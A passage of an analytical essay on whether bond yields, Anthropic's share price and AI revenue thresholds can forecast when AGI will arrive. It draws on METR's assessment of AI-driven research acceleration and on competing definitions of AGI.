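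where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, γ equal to 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. With growth of 30%, it is 31%.

Chow and colleagues write that share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today. A risk of extinction would also lower share prices.

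Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post. They pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

If investors are uncertain about AGI, the signal is much weaker than the 31% suggests. They value a 30-year bond mainly for the futures in which they neither die nor become enormously rich, because otherwise the repayment is worth almost nothing to them. A 10% chance of transformative AI early in the bond's life lowers its price by about 10%, which adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly yield over 30 years. Even a 50% chance adds just over two points. A modest chance of AGI could therefore go unnoticed among the other things that move interest rates.

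### Why have bond yields risen?

Real rates are no longer low. In August 2026, 30-year US real yields were about 3%, close to their highest in 18 years, according to CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The theory predicts that yields will rise if investors expect AGI, but AI could also raise them without anyone expecting AGI. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by then, twice as much as in all of 2025, and lenders wanted higher returns to buy them. Governments were also borrowing heavily.

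Strategists at the bank ING tried to separate these causes. They attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and roughly 70% of that fifth to expectations of higher productivity and growth, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. So expectations of growth from AI would explain about a seventh of the rise. The investment firm Pimco thought AI mattered even less. It attributed the rise in yields up to June mainly to the Iran war, which had pushed up inflation and made investors expect higher rates from the Federal Reserve, according to Bloomberg's *Pimco Says Treasury Yields Driven by Fed Bets, Not AI, for Now* (2026).

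A better test is how yields respond to AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took the releases as signs that AGI was coming sooner, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

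Andrews and Farboodi then used the forecasting site Metaculus to separate good news from bad. A release counted as good news if the median forecast for AGI's arrival moved earlier around that date. Yields fell mainly around the good news, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. It also makes the result harder to reconcile with the theory, because yields should have risen most on those dates.

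In a standard model, the falls imply that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. The second reading is hard to believe. If the cuts were permanent, 30 releases would have lowered the yearly chance by about three points, so investors would have had to believe it was at least 3% in 2022.

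Other models allow yields to fall even when investors expect faster growth. If AI mostly enriches people who own shares, everyone else may expect lower wages and save more, and much of that saving will go into safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model with different kinds of households in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gets the opposite result by assuming that households with more wealth when AGI arrives will control more of the AI labour. People then compete to build wealth beforehand, and one-year rates rise to 10–16%.

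Economists at the San Francisco Fed and Brookings checked whether AI news could explain the rise since 2020 in the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026, "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?"). Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point. But over the three-day windows around AI releases, each of their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so the increase must have happened at other times.

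AI could still be a cause, because investors also learn about it from company accounts, spending plans and leaks. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and say they may have misclassified some events. But theory now allows rates to move in either direction, so neither the high yields of 2026 nor the falls around model releases are good evidence about when AGI will come.

### Have investors underrated AI?

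If Larsen's trend holds, shareholders are making an enormous mistake. Investors do seem to have underestimated Anthropic before. They valued it at $183 billion in September 2025, $965 billion by June 2026 and $1.8 trillion, fully diluted, when it listed. In October 2026, after the slow third quarter, they cut their forecasts for the end of the year to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS. That figure is presumably for the run rate, which had already reached $81 billion by the end of that month.

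A tenfold rise in 14 months doesn't prove that the earlier price was wrong. If investors think a company has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1.8 trillion and will otherwise be worthless, a fair price is $180 billion. If they are right, about one such bet in ten will pay off tenfold, and people will tend to remember that one. A fair test would also have to include the AI companies that disappointed their investors.

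Private investors set most of those earlier prices, and few outsiders could have bought shares even if they thought them too cheap. That explanation for a low price is weaker now that anyone can buy Anthropic shares on Nasdaq. But people who expect AGI by 2028 may not have enough money to move the price much, and some buyers pay little attention to price, such as index funds, which buy shares in proportion to a company's size. Index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

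The share price has also been too unstable to serve as a precise forecast. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares fell as low as $73.85 on November 25 and rose to a record $122.18 on December 3. In the simple valuation above, that rise increases the revenue needed in 2030 from about $340 billion to $570 billion.

Investors could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and given their track record with Anthropic, the chance that the price is too low is higher than its volatility alone would suggest. For Larsen's trend to hold, they would have to be wrong by much more. On the assumptions in the top row of the table, someone certain that Anthropic would reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028 should have been willing to pay about $2,700 a share, 22 times the record price.

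## What revenue has been proposed as a sign of AGI?

A revenue trend can be used to predict when AGI will arrive only if someone specifies how much revenue would indicate AGI. Proposed figures range from $100 billion to $100 trillion, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Threshold | What it counts | Who proposed it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Yearly revenue of the leading AI company | Larsen (floor) | AGI in 2026 seemed unlikely |
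| $100 billion | OpenAI's total profit, not per year | OpenAI and Microsoft, reportedly in 2023 | The most that early investors could receive |
| $1 trillion or more | Yearly revenue of the leading AI company | A critic of Larsen's floor | Walmart and Toyota take in far more than $100 billion and are nowhere near AGI |
| $10 trillion | Yearly revenue of the leading AI company | Larsen (ceiling) | The whole AI industry would then rival the world economy |
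| $100 trillion | Yearly revenue of the frontier AI companies combined | AI Futures Project | AI would make up most of world GDP |

### Is $100 billion too low?

Larsen's floor is simply the level Anthropic's revenue trend reaches at the end of 2026. A commenter on his post thought it far too low and wanted at least $1 trillion, preferably closer to $10 trillion. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, and $100 billion is less than a tenth of a percent of world GDP.

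Another commenter replied that Walmart and Toyota don't create new consumption. Walmart gets a large share of what people would spend anyway, and if its revenue doubled, that would most likely be because shoppers had left other stores.

That reply is only partly right, because much of what companies pay Anthropic also comes out of existing budgets for contractors or other software. The bigger difference is that Walmart passes about three-quarters of its revenue on to the suppliers of its goods, while a payment to Anthropic buys work that a person would otherwise have done or that nobody would have done. The size of a supermarket chain is therefore a poor guide to what an AI developer would earn.

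Walmart's sales also have no bearing on where the floor should be. Larsen claims only that AGI won't arrive while the leading AI company has less than $100 billion of revenue, not that any company with that much has AGI. A critic who prefers a floor of $1 trillion therefore has to argue that AGI couldn't exist at a company earning, say, $300 billion. Raising the floor to $1 trillion would, however, delay the earliest date by a year if revenue grows tenfold annually, and by more than two and a half years at the 2.4-fold annual pace of August to October 2026.

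Whether a revenue threshold has been met also depends on which companies count as AI companies. Nvidia's revenue has passed $100 billion a year, so it would already have met Larsen's floor if chipmakers counted. For this or a similar reason, the AI Futures Project excludes Nvidia from its revenue forecasts and uses only the leading developer of AI models.

A threshold tied to one occupation would be easier to justify. A commenter on the group's *Q1 2026 timelines update* suggests watching for when revenue from AI coding is about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. If the world's roughly 30 million engineers earn an average of $40,000 each (an invented but plausible figure), their combined income is $1.2 trillion a year. But reaching this threshold would be a sign that AI had automated coding, which is less than AGI. AI could also automate coding without its revenue ever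 getting that high, since an AI that did every engineer's job for a fifth of the pay would bring in only $240 billion a year.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft definition

The best-known financial definition of AGI comes from a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a test they could apply. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves much open to legal dispute.

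Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes a December 2024 report by The Information on an unpublished 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profit its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which was about $100 billion.

This $100 billion is cumulative profit, whereas Larsen's is a yearly rate of revenue. A company that keeps 25% of its revenue as profit would need $400 billion in total sales to reach it, over any number of years. The wording also requires only the ability to generate the profit, so OpenAI, which lost money in 2025, could in principle have met the test while still unprofitable.

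The $100 billion figure came from the cap on investors' returns, so it isn't evidence of how much AGI would earn. It kept Microsoft from losing its rights before the technology could repay its investment. A company can also earn that much without AGI, as Apple makes roughly $100 billion in profit every year by selling phones, computers and services.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Billions of dollars depended on a workable definition, but in April the companies stopped relying on one and used fixed dates instead. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's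 licence runs through 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, which seems the only sensible reading.

### Would $10 trillion make AI most of the economy?

Larsen gives more reasoning for the $10 trillion ceiling than for the floor, mostly arithmetic. World GDP was $118 trillion in 2025, according to a World Bank figure cited by Mint, so $10 trillion is about 8% of world GDP. Larsen rounds this to 10% and infers that the whole AI industry would be earning 50–100% of current world GDP.

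That inference assumes that the leading company earns only a tenth to a fifth of the industry's revenue, which was about right in early 2026. *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, by the economist Brad DeLong, gives an estimate that customers paid $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $4.7 billion, about 16% of the total.

By the summer, Anthropic's share of industry revenue had risen to roughly a third, based on the total of $175 billion to $200 billion that You and Bye cite. If a company with a third of the industry's revenue earns $10 trillion, the industry earns about $30 trillion, or a quarter of current world GDP.

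A quarter of world GDP is still enormous, but it is much easier to imagine AI earning that much without AGI than earning all of it. So Larsen's stated reason for the ceiling is two to four times weaker than it looks.

The one-third figure for the leader's share is also uncertain. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate rose 70% during the third quarter, much faster than Anthropic's, and another such quarter would cut that share. But if Anthropic grew tenfold a year, as Larsen's first premise holds, and its rivals grew more slowly, it might end up with nine-tenths of the industry's revenue. The whole industry would then earn only about $11 trillion, less than a tenth of GDP, when Anthropic reached $10 trillion. So the more Anthropic outgrows its rivals, the less the industry's size supports the ceiling.

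### Why revenue is not a share of GDP

Dividing AI revenue by world GDP helps show how large that revenue is, but the result isn't the share of the economy that AI produces, because GDP counts only value added.

The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives rough proportions from an Exponential View report. When a customer pays $100 to Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, about $60 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI to use their models, and about $30 of that goes to a cloud provider. The three companies' revenue adds up to $190, but Cursor keeps $40 of the customer's money, the model developer $30 and the cloud provider $30.

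The industry estimates of $175 billion to $200 billion already exclude this double counting, but Anthropic's own revenue doesn't. In the Cursor example, Anthropic would report $60 of revenue while adding $30 of value. Its one-third share is therefore a gross figure divided by a net one, and its share of the industry's value added is probably lower.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much lower value added is than revenue. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure. That leaves at most about $7.3 billion of value added, or 45 cents per dollar of revenue. Subtracting the fees it paid to sales partners, which were at least $2.7 billion, lowers this to about 28 cents. (Statisticians may treat some of the spending on training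 as investment in a lasting asset, which would raise the figure.) At 28 to 45 cents per dollar, a company with $10 trillion of revenue would add $2.8 trillion to $4.5 trillion of value, between 2% and 4% of current world GDP.

Even value added doesn't show how much AI has enlarged the economy, because businesses buy most AI as an input to something else. Suppose an insurer pays an outsourcing firm $3 million a year to process claims, then switches to an AI that does the same job for $1 million. The insurer sells the same policies at the same prices. AI revenue has risen by $1 million, but GDP hasn't changed. The outsourcing firm's value added has fallen by $3 million, while the insurer's has risen by $2 million and that of the AI company and its suppliers has risen by $1 million. GDP rises only when the people who used to process claims find other productive work, or when the AI does something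 that nobody was doing before.

An industry's revenue could in principle exceed GDP. Firms sell so much to each other that their combined sales are roughly twice GDP. The AI Futures Project's threshold of $100 trillion in AI revenue would be about 85% of current GDP but less than half of all current sales.

World GDP won't stay at $118 trillion. With ordinary growth and inflation totaling 5% a year, it would be about $137 trillion in 2028, and $10 trillion would be 7% of it. If AI doubled the size of the world economy, $100 trillion would be 42% of the new total, less than the "most of world GDP" that the threshold is supposed to represent.

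You and Bye leave the exact relation between AI revenue and GDP open, but they are surely right that a new industry earning more than $10 trillion would change the world dramatically. Still, we can't tell from the ratio of AI revenue to GDP how much of the world's work AI is doing.

### What would AI earn by doing people's work?

A more natural comparison is with what people earn, since employers already put a price on the cognitive work that AGI would do.

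The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimates that about 52% of the world's income goes to workers, including the self-employed. With world GDP at $118 trillion, that is about $61 trillion a year.

There is no official figure for how much of this pays for work done at a computer. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's rough estimate of $22 trillion a year for tasks that people can do remotely, a little over a third of all labour income. That figure may somewhat overstate pay, since part of GDP goes to the owners of buildings, machines and companies.

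AI's revenue from this work would depend on the price. Current pay is close to an upper limit, because few customers would pay an AI more than a person for the same job. Competition could push the price far below that, towards the cost of the computing power. The table shows what the whole AI industry would earn in a year at three prices, along with Anthropic's much higher estimate of the value of knowledge work.

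| Work that AI takes over | At the present cost | At half the cost | At a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people can do remotely (Epoch AI) | $22 trillion | $11 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| Knowledge work (Anthropic) | $40 trillion | $20 trillion | $4 trillion |
| All paid work, including physical work | $61 trillion | $31 trillion | $6.1 trillion |

The right-hand column assumes that customers would buy no more work than they do now, which is probably too pessimistic. If legal advice cost a tenth as much, people would buy much more of it. If they bought five times as much, revenue would be half of what lawyers earn today instead of a tenth.

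These figures support Larsen's ceiling better than his own reasoning does. If the leading company earned $10 trillion and had a third of the industry's revenue, the industry would earn $30 trillion. That is more than the $22 trillion in the top row, even if AI work cost as much as human work. AI would also have to do a good deal of physical work, or a vast amount of work that nobody pays for today. The case is less clear on Anthropic's estimate of $40 trillion, since AI could earn $30 trillion by taking over three-quarters of knowledge work at full price, though competition would make prices that high hard to sustain.

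The same method gives a threshold for the leading company, assuming it earns a third of the estimated $22 trillion. The next table shows when Anthropic would reach that threshold from its October 2026 run rate of $81 billion. The growth rates come from Larsen, Anthropic's third quarter and the three months to October.

| Price of AI work | Leading company's revenue | At 10x a year | At 4.6x a year | At 2.4x a year |
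|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of present cost | $0.7 trillion | October 2027 | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| Half of present cost | $3.7 trillion | June 2028 | May 2029 | March 2031 |
| Present cost | $7.3 trillion | October 2028 | October 2029 | December 2031 |

The lowest of these thresholds is a little below $1 trillion, the midpoint of Larsen's range on a logarithmic scale, and the other two are well above it. The critic who wanted a floor of about $1 trillion was therefore more accurate than Larsen, at least if AGI has to be widely used before it counts. The table gives the revenue after AI has taken over all of this work, and the first AGI could exist for some time before then.

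The biggest unknown in the table is the price of cognitive work done by AI. Cognitive work is worth trillions of dollars a year, but the revenue threshold would be ten times lower if AI companies sold it at a tenth of its present cost. This tenfold range is narrower than the 100-fold range between Larsen's floor and ceiling, and unlike his floor, it doesn't depend on a prior belief about when AGI will arrive.

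### Anthropic's $40 trillion market

Anthropic has used the value of human work in much the same way to impress investors. Companies going public often estimate their total addressable market, the yearly revenue they would have if they captured every possible sale. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would put its market at more than $30 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*). The estimate was based on all the work AI models could do, rather than on what companies spend on software.

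The October prospectus gave no figure under that name, but it valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*.

Anthropic's $40 trillion is an estimate of "economic value", which may include the profits and returns on capital that go with the work. As an estimate of pay alone, it would be implausibly high, because it is about two-thirds of the world's labour income and would leave only a third for workers such as farmers, builders, nurses and factory workers. If workers receive 52% of the value, as they do in the economy as a whole, their pay comes to about $21 trillion, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure. On this reading, the two estimates agree about the work, but Anthropic's also counts the income that goes to capital.

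The investment newsletter writer Fred Hickey called the earlier $30 trillion claim absurd because US GDP is only $32.5 trillion, but Anthropic sells to the whole world, so US GDP is a bad comparison. A better objection is that companies rarely capture much of the market they describe. When Uber went public in 2019, it claimed a market of $6 trillion, based on all the miles people travel by car and public transport. Its revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, less than 1% of that. The same fraction of $40 trillion would give Anthropic about $290 billion a year, which is well above its current revenue but in the lower part of Larsen's range.

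The prospectus presents the near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers more productive, a more modest aim than replacing everyone. If their productivity rose by 10% and the AI company kept a tenth of the gain, as Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI, the company would bring in $400 billion a year. Anthropic also cites, but considers too low, a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031. Spread over six years, that is a little under $4 trillion a year, or about a tenth of the headline figure.

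Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for his company valuations, rejects such numbers. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), he dismisses as "fiction" a $22 trillion estimate of the AI market that bankers made for Elon Musk's xAI. But he estimates that Anthropic would still need revenue of about $1.2 trillion in ten years to justify a valuation of $2 trillion, assuming generous profit margins. All AI companies together, which he conservatively values at $5 trillion, would need $5 trillion a year. That is more than twice what the industry would earn by doing every remote task in the world at a tenth of its present cost.

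## Could AGI come before the revenue, or the revenue without AGI?

Larsen's second premise makes sense only if AGI would bring in a great deal of money and no company could earn that much without it. Either claim could be false on its own. If the first is false, AGI could arrive earlier than the revenue trend implies, while the leading AI company is still small. If the second is false, AGI could arrive later, well after a company passes $10 trillion a year.

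### Would AGI quickly earn trillions?

One defender of the argument, replying to Larsen's post, expected a company with AGI to reach $1 trillion of revenue fairly soon, then $10 trillion, then $100 trillion. The first figure is plausible. If Anthropic's compute grows 3.3-fold in 2026, the company will end the year with about 4 million H100-equivalents. If each could run one AI worker, and customers paid as much for it as a senior software engineer earns, $310,000 a year, annual revenue would be $1.2 trillion.

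At the same price, $10 trillion would take eight times as many chips, and if compute triples every year, growing eightfold takes almost two years. One worker per chip is an arbitrary assumption that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But if a chip could run ten workers, customers would have to find jobs for 40 million of them, which would also take time.

Amodei expects a lag of a year or two, possibly longer, between very powerful AI and revenue in the trillions. A bank can't hand its loan decisions to a new AI until its lawyers, auditors and regulators agree, however good the AI is. Companies also have to reorganize before they get the full benefit of a new technology. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't get half their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920. Many owners began by replacing a steam engine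 with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

AGI should spread much faster than electric motors did, because it could work through the software that office staff already use and could help plan its own introduction. A lag of a few years seems more likely than one of four decades.

Even a short lag between AGI and the revenue it produces matters a lot when revenue is growing fast. Suppose AGI leads to revenue of $10 trillion, but only two years after it arrives. If revenue grows tenfold a year, the leading company's annual revenue is just $100 billion when AGI arrives, so a two-year lag spans the whole of Larsen's range. If revenue grows 2.4-fold a year, Anthropic's pace from August to October 2026, the company's revenue is $1.7 trillion when AGI arrives.

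### How much of the value would the company keep?

AGI could also be widely used and still earn little, if competition pushed its price down towards its cost. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that since the Second World War, innovators in American business outside farming have captured only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* Customers got most of the rest through lower prices.

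In the estimate, an innovator starts with about 7% of the yearly gain, and those profits then shrink by about 20% a year as rivals copy the idea or improve on it. A net discount rate of 9% a year reproduces the result, since 7% × 9 / (9 + 20) is 2.2%.

Nordhaus measured profits above the normal return on investment, not revenue. Suppose an AI legal review is worth $1,000 to the customer. It costs the AI company $100, including a normal return for its investors, and sells for $120. The total gain is $900, of which the company keeps $20, or 2.2%. Its revenue is $120, or 12% of what the review is worth. If the review cost $10 and sold for $32, the company would again keep 2.2% of the gain, but its revenue would be about 3% of what the review is worth.

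The estimate is a good reason to expect AI prices to end up much nearer to cost than to the value of the work, though it doesn't imply that AI revenue will be 2% of anything. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd says that revenue could in principle overstate or understate AI's value, but he thinks it more likely to understate it because of fierce competition from open models. Anthropic's prospectus also warns that customers may switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, and the price cuts of 2026 suggest that competition is pushing prices down.

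Farm machinery is an extreme case. A commenter on Larsen's post asked whether tractors would have counted as AGI to people in the Middle Ages, when most people worked the land. Machines did eventually do most of that work, and farming's share of the US workforce fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2%. Yet Deere, the largest maker of farm machinery, takes in only about $50 billion a year. Food became cheap, and people spent the money they saved on other things.

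Farm workers moved into jobs that tractors couldn't do, and most spending moved with them. AGI could also do many of the new jobs, so AI revenue, unlike tractor revenue, could follow spending into new industries.

Competition alone probably wouldn't keep AGI's revenue below Larsen's floor. Americans spend roughly $500 billion a year on electricity, even though many companies sell it and its prices are closely regulated. If AI took over all the remote work that Epoch AI values at $22 trillion a year, even 2.2% of that would be about $480 billion, not counting the much larger revenue needed to cover costs. Low prices are a bigger problem for anyone who expects AGI to bring a single company $10 trillion in revenue.

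### Would the company sell its best models?

Slow adoption and low prices would limit revenue only if the AGI were for sale. A company might prefer to keep it and use its chips to develop the next model instead of serving customers. It might also think the model too dangerous to release.

Anthropic has already done a mild version of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and quotes Amodei as saying that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the latest version, Mythos 5.2, is available only to vetted organizations working on cybersecurity and biomedical research.

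Anthropic's revenue did not visibly suffer while Mythos was off the general market. Its run rate rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. A company can therefore grow very fast on its second-best models, and outsiders may learn little about its best model from its sales.

Anthropic couldn't stop selling altogether, because it has to pay for compute. A company would most likely use its newest model internally and sell older or weaker ones. If customers are four months behind, revenue on the day AGI arrives is lower by a factor of 2.2 at tenfold annual growth, or 1.3 at 2.4-fold growth. That is too little to rule out a threshold of $100 billion, though withholding AGI for years could reduce revenue enough to do so.

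Governments could also restrict sales. A law against selling models that help with hacking or biological weapons might keep an AGI off the market while its developer went on using it for research. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress make leading developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. These waits slow research but leave companies free to sell their models.

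Outsiders can't easily judge how willing Anthropic is to forgo sales. Amodei writes that the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees that it sometimes happens, but not always.

### How close to AGI is Anthropic at $81 billion?

Larsen's test for AGI is whether AI research would suffer more from losing its AIs than from losing its humans. This test is easier to apply than most. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying almost exactly this question. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81 billion by the time METR finished.

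METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment from Anthropic.

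The main public measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain.

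These figures allow a rough version of Larsen's test. If research now runs at twice its old speed and AI supplies 80% of the increase, removing the AIs would slow it to about 1.2 times the old speed, a 40% drop. Removing the humans would almost certainly slow it more, since METR found that AI mostly assists researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. By Larsen's definition, then, Anthropic did not have AGI at $81 billion.

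Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

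Bottlenecks help explain the gap. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if research strictly needs other work alongside code, faster coding can help only up to a limit. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times faster. The same work then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so output rises only 1.85-fold, and even instant coding would only double it.

METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Other ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the best models are approaching the maximum score on many of them. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make its recent pace look more impressive than it is. But METR may be underestimating how quickly further automation will speed up progress.

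Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

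Anthropic later told investors, on November 10, that it had crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic based this claim on forecasts for later models and its general pace of improvement, not on anything its existing models had shown. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

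The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a forecast. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast, and the filing doesn't say which models it means or when Anthropic expects them. The evidence also put past models close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures, and most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

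Doubling the pace of research is a much lower bar than AGI. The same policy also has a stricter test than Larsen's, which is whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to passing it.

Larsen's bar lies between the two, and Anthropic could reach it with fairly modest revenue. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. From $81 billion, the run rate would reach about $145 billion in mid-2027 at 2.4-fold annual growth and about $375 billion at tenfold growth.

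Extending a short internal trend is an unreliable way to predict a date, and METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during its work. But METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, so the date isn't absurd. If the date is roughly right, AGI in Larsen's sense will arrive in the lower part of his revenue range, before AI has taken over most office work. In this case, the choice of definition could change the revenue at which AGI arrives by a factor of ten or more, though Larsen thought it hardly mattered.

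### Could AI earn $10 trillion without being AGI?

A commenter on Larsen's post could easily imagine AI companies earning $10 trillion a year from models like today's, if those models had ten years to spread. The commenter guessed that the world already spends about that much on engineers, doctors, lawyers and similar experts. An AI that outperformed nearly all of them could earn much of that money while still being bad at comedy, manual labour or building better AI.

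The defender of Larsen's argument replied that a company can earn $10 trillion only if its AI is used almost everywhere. An AI that lacked a major skill couldn't be sold for any industry or role that needed it. An AI that sold that widely would therefore have no major gaps, and would probably be AGI. The defender made a possible exception for robotics and skilled manual work.

People can fill the gaps more easily than this reply implies. A law firm doesn't need an AI that can do everything a lawyer does. It can give the AI the research and drafting, and keep people for appearing in court and reassuring clients. A missing skill then reduces what the firm will pay, but doesn't prevent the sale. Coding agents sell very well even though programmers still have to supervise them.

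Some skills, such as deciding which experiments will lead to better models, are also worth far more to AI developers than to anyone else. Only a tiny share of the world's workers make those decisions for a living, so an AI that was bad at them would lose almost no customers. It could earn trillions from accountants, engineers and hospitals and still fail Larsen's test.

A product can earn trillions of dollars without being intelligent. The world uses about 100 million barrels of oil a day, which at $70 a barrel costs more than $2.5 trillion a year. Oil earns that much because it is an input to so many other things, and AI could earn as much for the same reason. But the oil industry took over a century to reach that level.

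The defender eventually conceded that AI not much better than today's might reach $10 trillion in revenue after another decade. Getting there from $81 billion would require growth of 62% a year, far below Anthropic's growth rate so far. Reaching $1 trillion in ten years would require only 29% a year, about the median for the seven US companies that have grown from $10 billion to $100 billion.

The concession may even go too far when applied to a single company. If the value of remote work grows by 5% a year, Epoch AI's figure of $22 trillion becomes about $36 trillion in ten years, and an industry whose leader earned $10 trillion might take in more than four-fifths of that. The industry would struggle to earn that much from AI with serious gaps, whereas revenue of one or two trillion dollars without AGI is much more plausible.

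The reply still supports a narrower claim about speed. The defender argued that if Anthropic or OpenAI reaches $10 trillion by 2029, slightly better versions of current models can't be the explanation, because there isn't time to build the products, change the industries and drive out the companies that refuse to adapt. Only something close to a drop-in replacement for human professionals could sell so fast.

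That seems right. The Tribune reported that by the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 with it over the previous year, including about 250 that had spent at least $10 million. To earn $10 trillion from 11,900 customers, Anthropic would need an average of about $840 million from each, enough to pay 8,400 people $100,000 a year. With ten times as many customers, the average would still be $84 million. Companies don't spend that much within two years on a tool that only makes their staff somewhat more productive.

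### How much of the revenue comes from coding?

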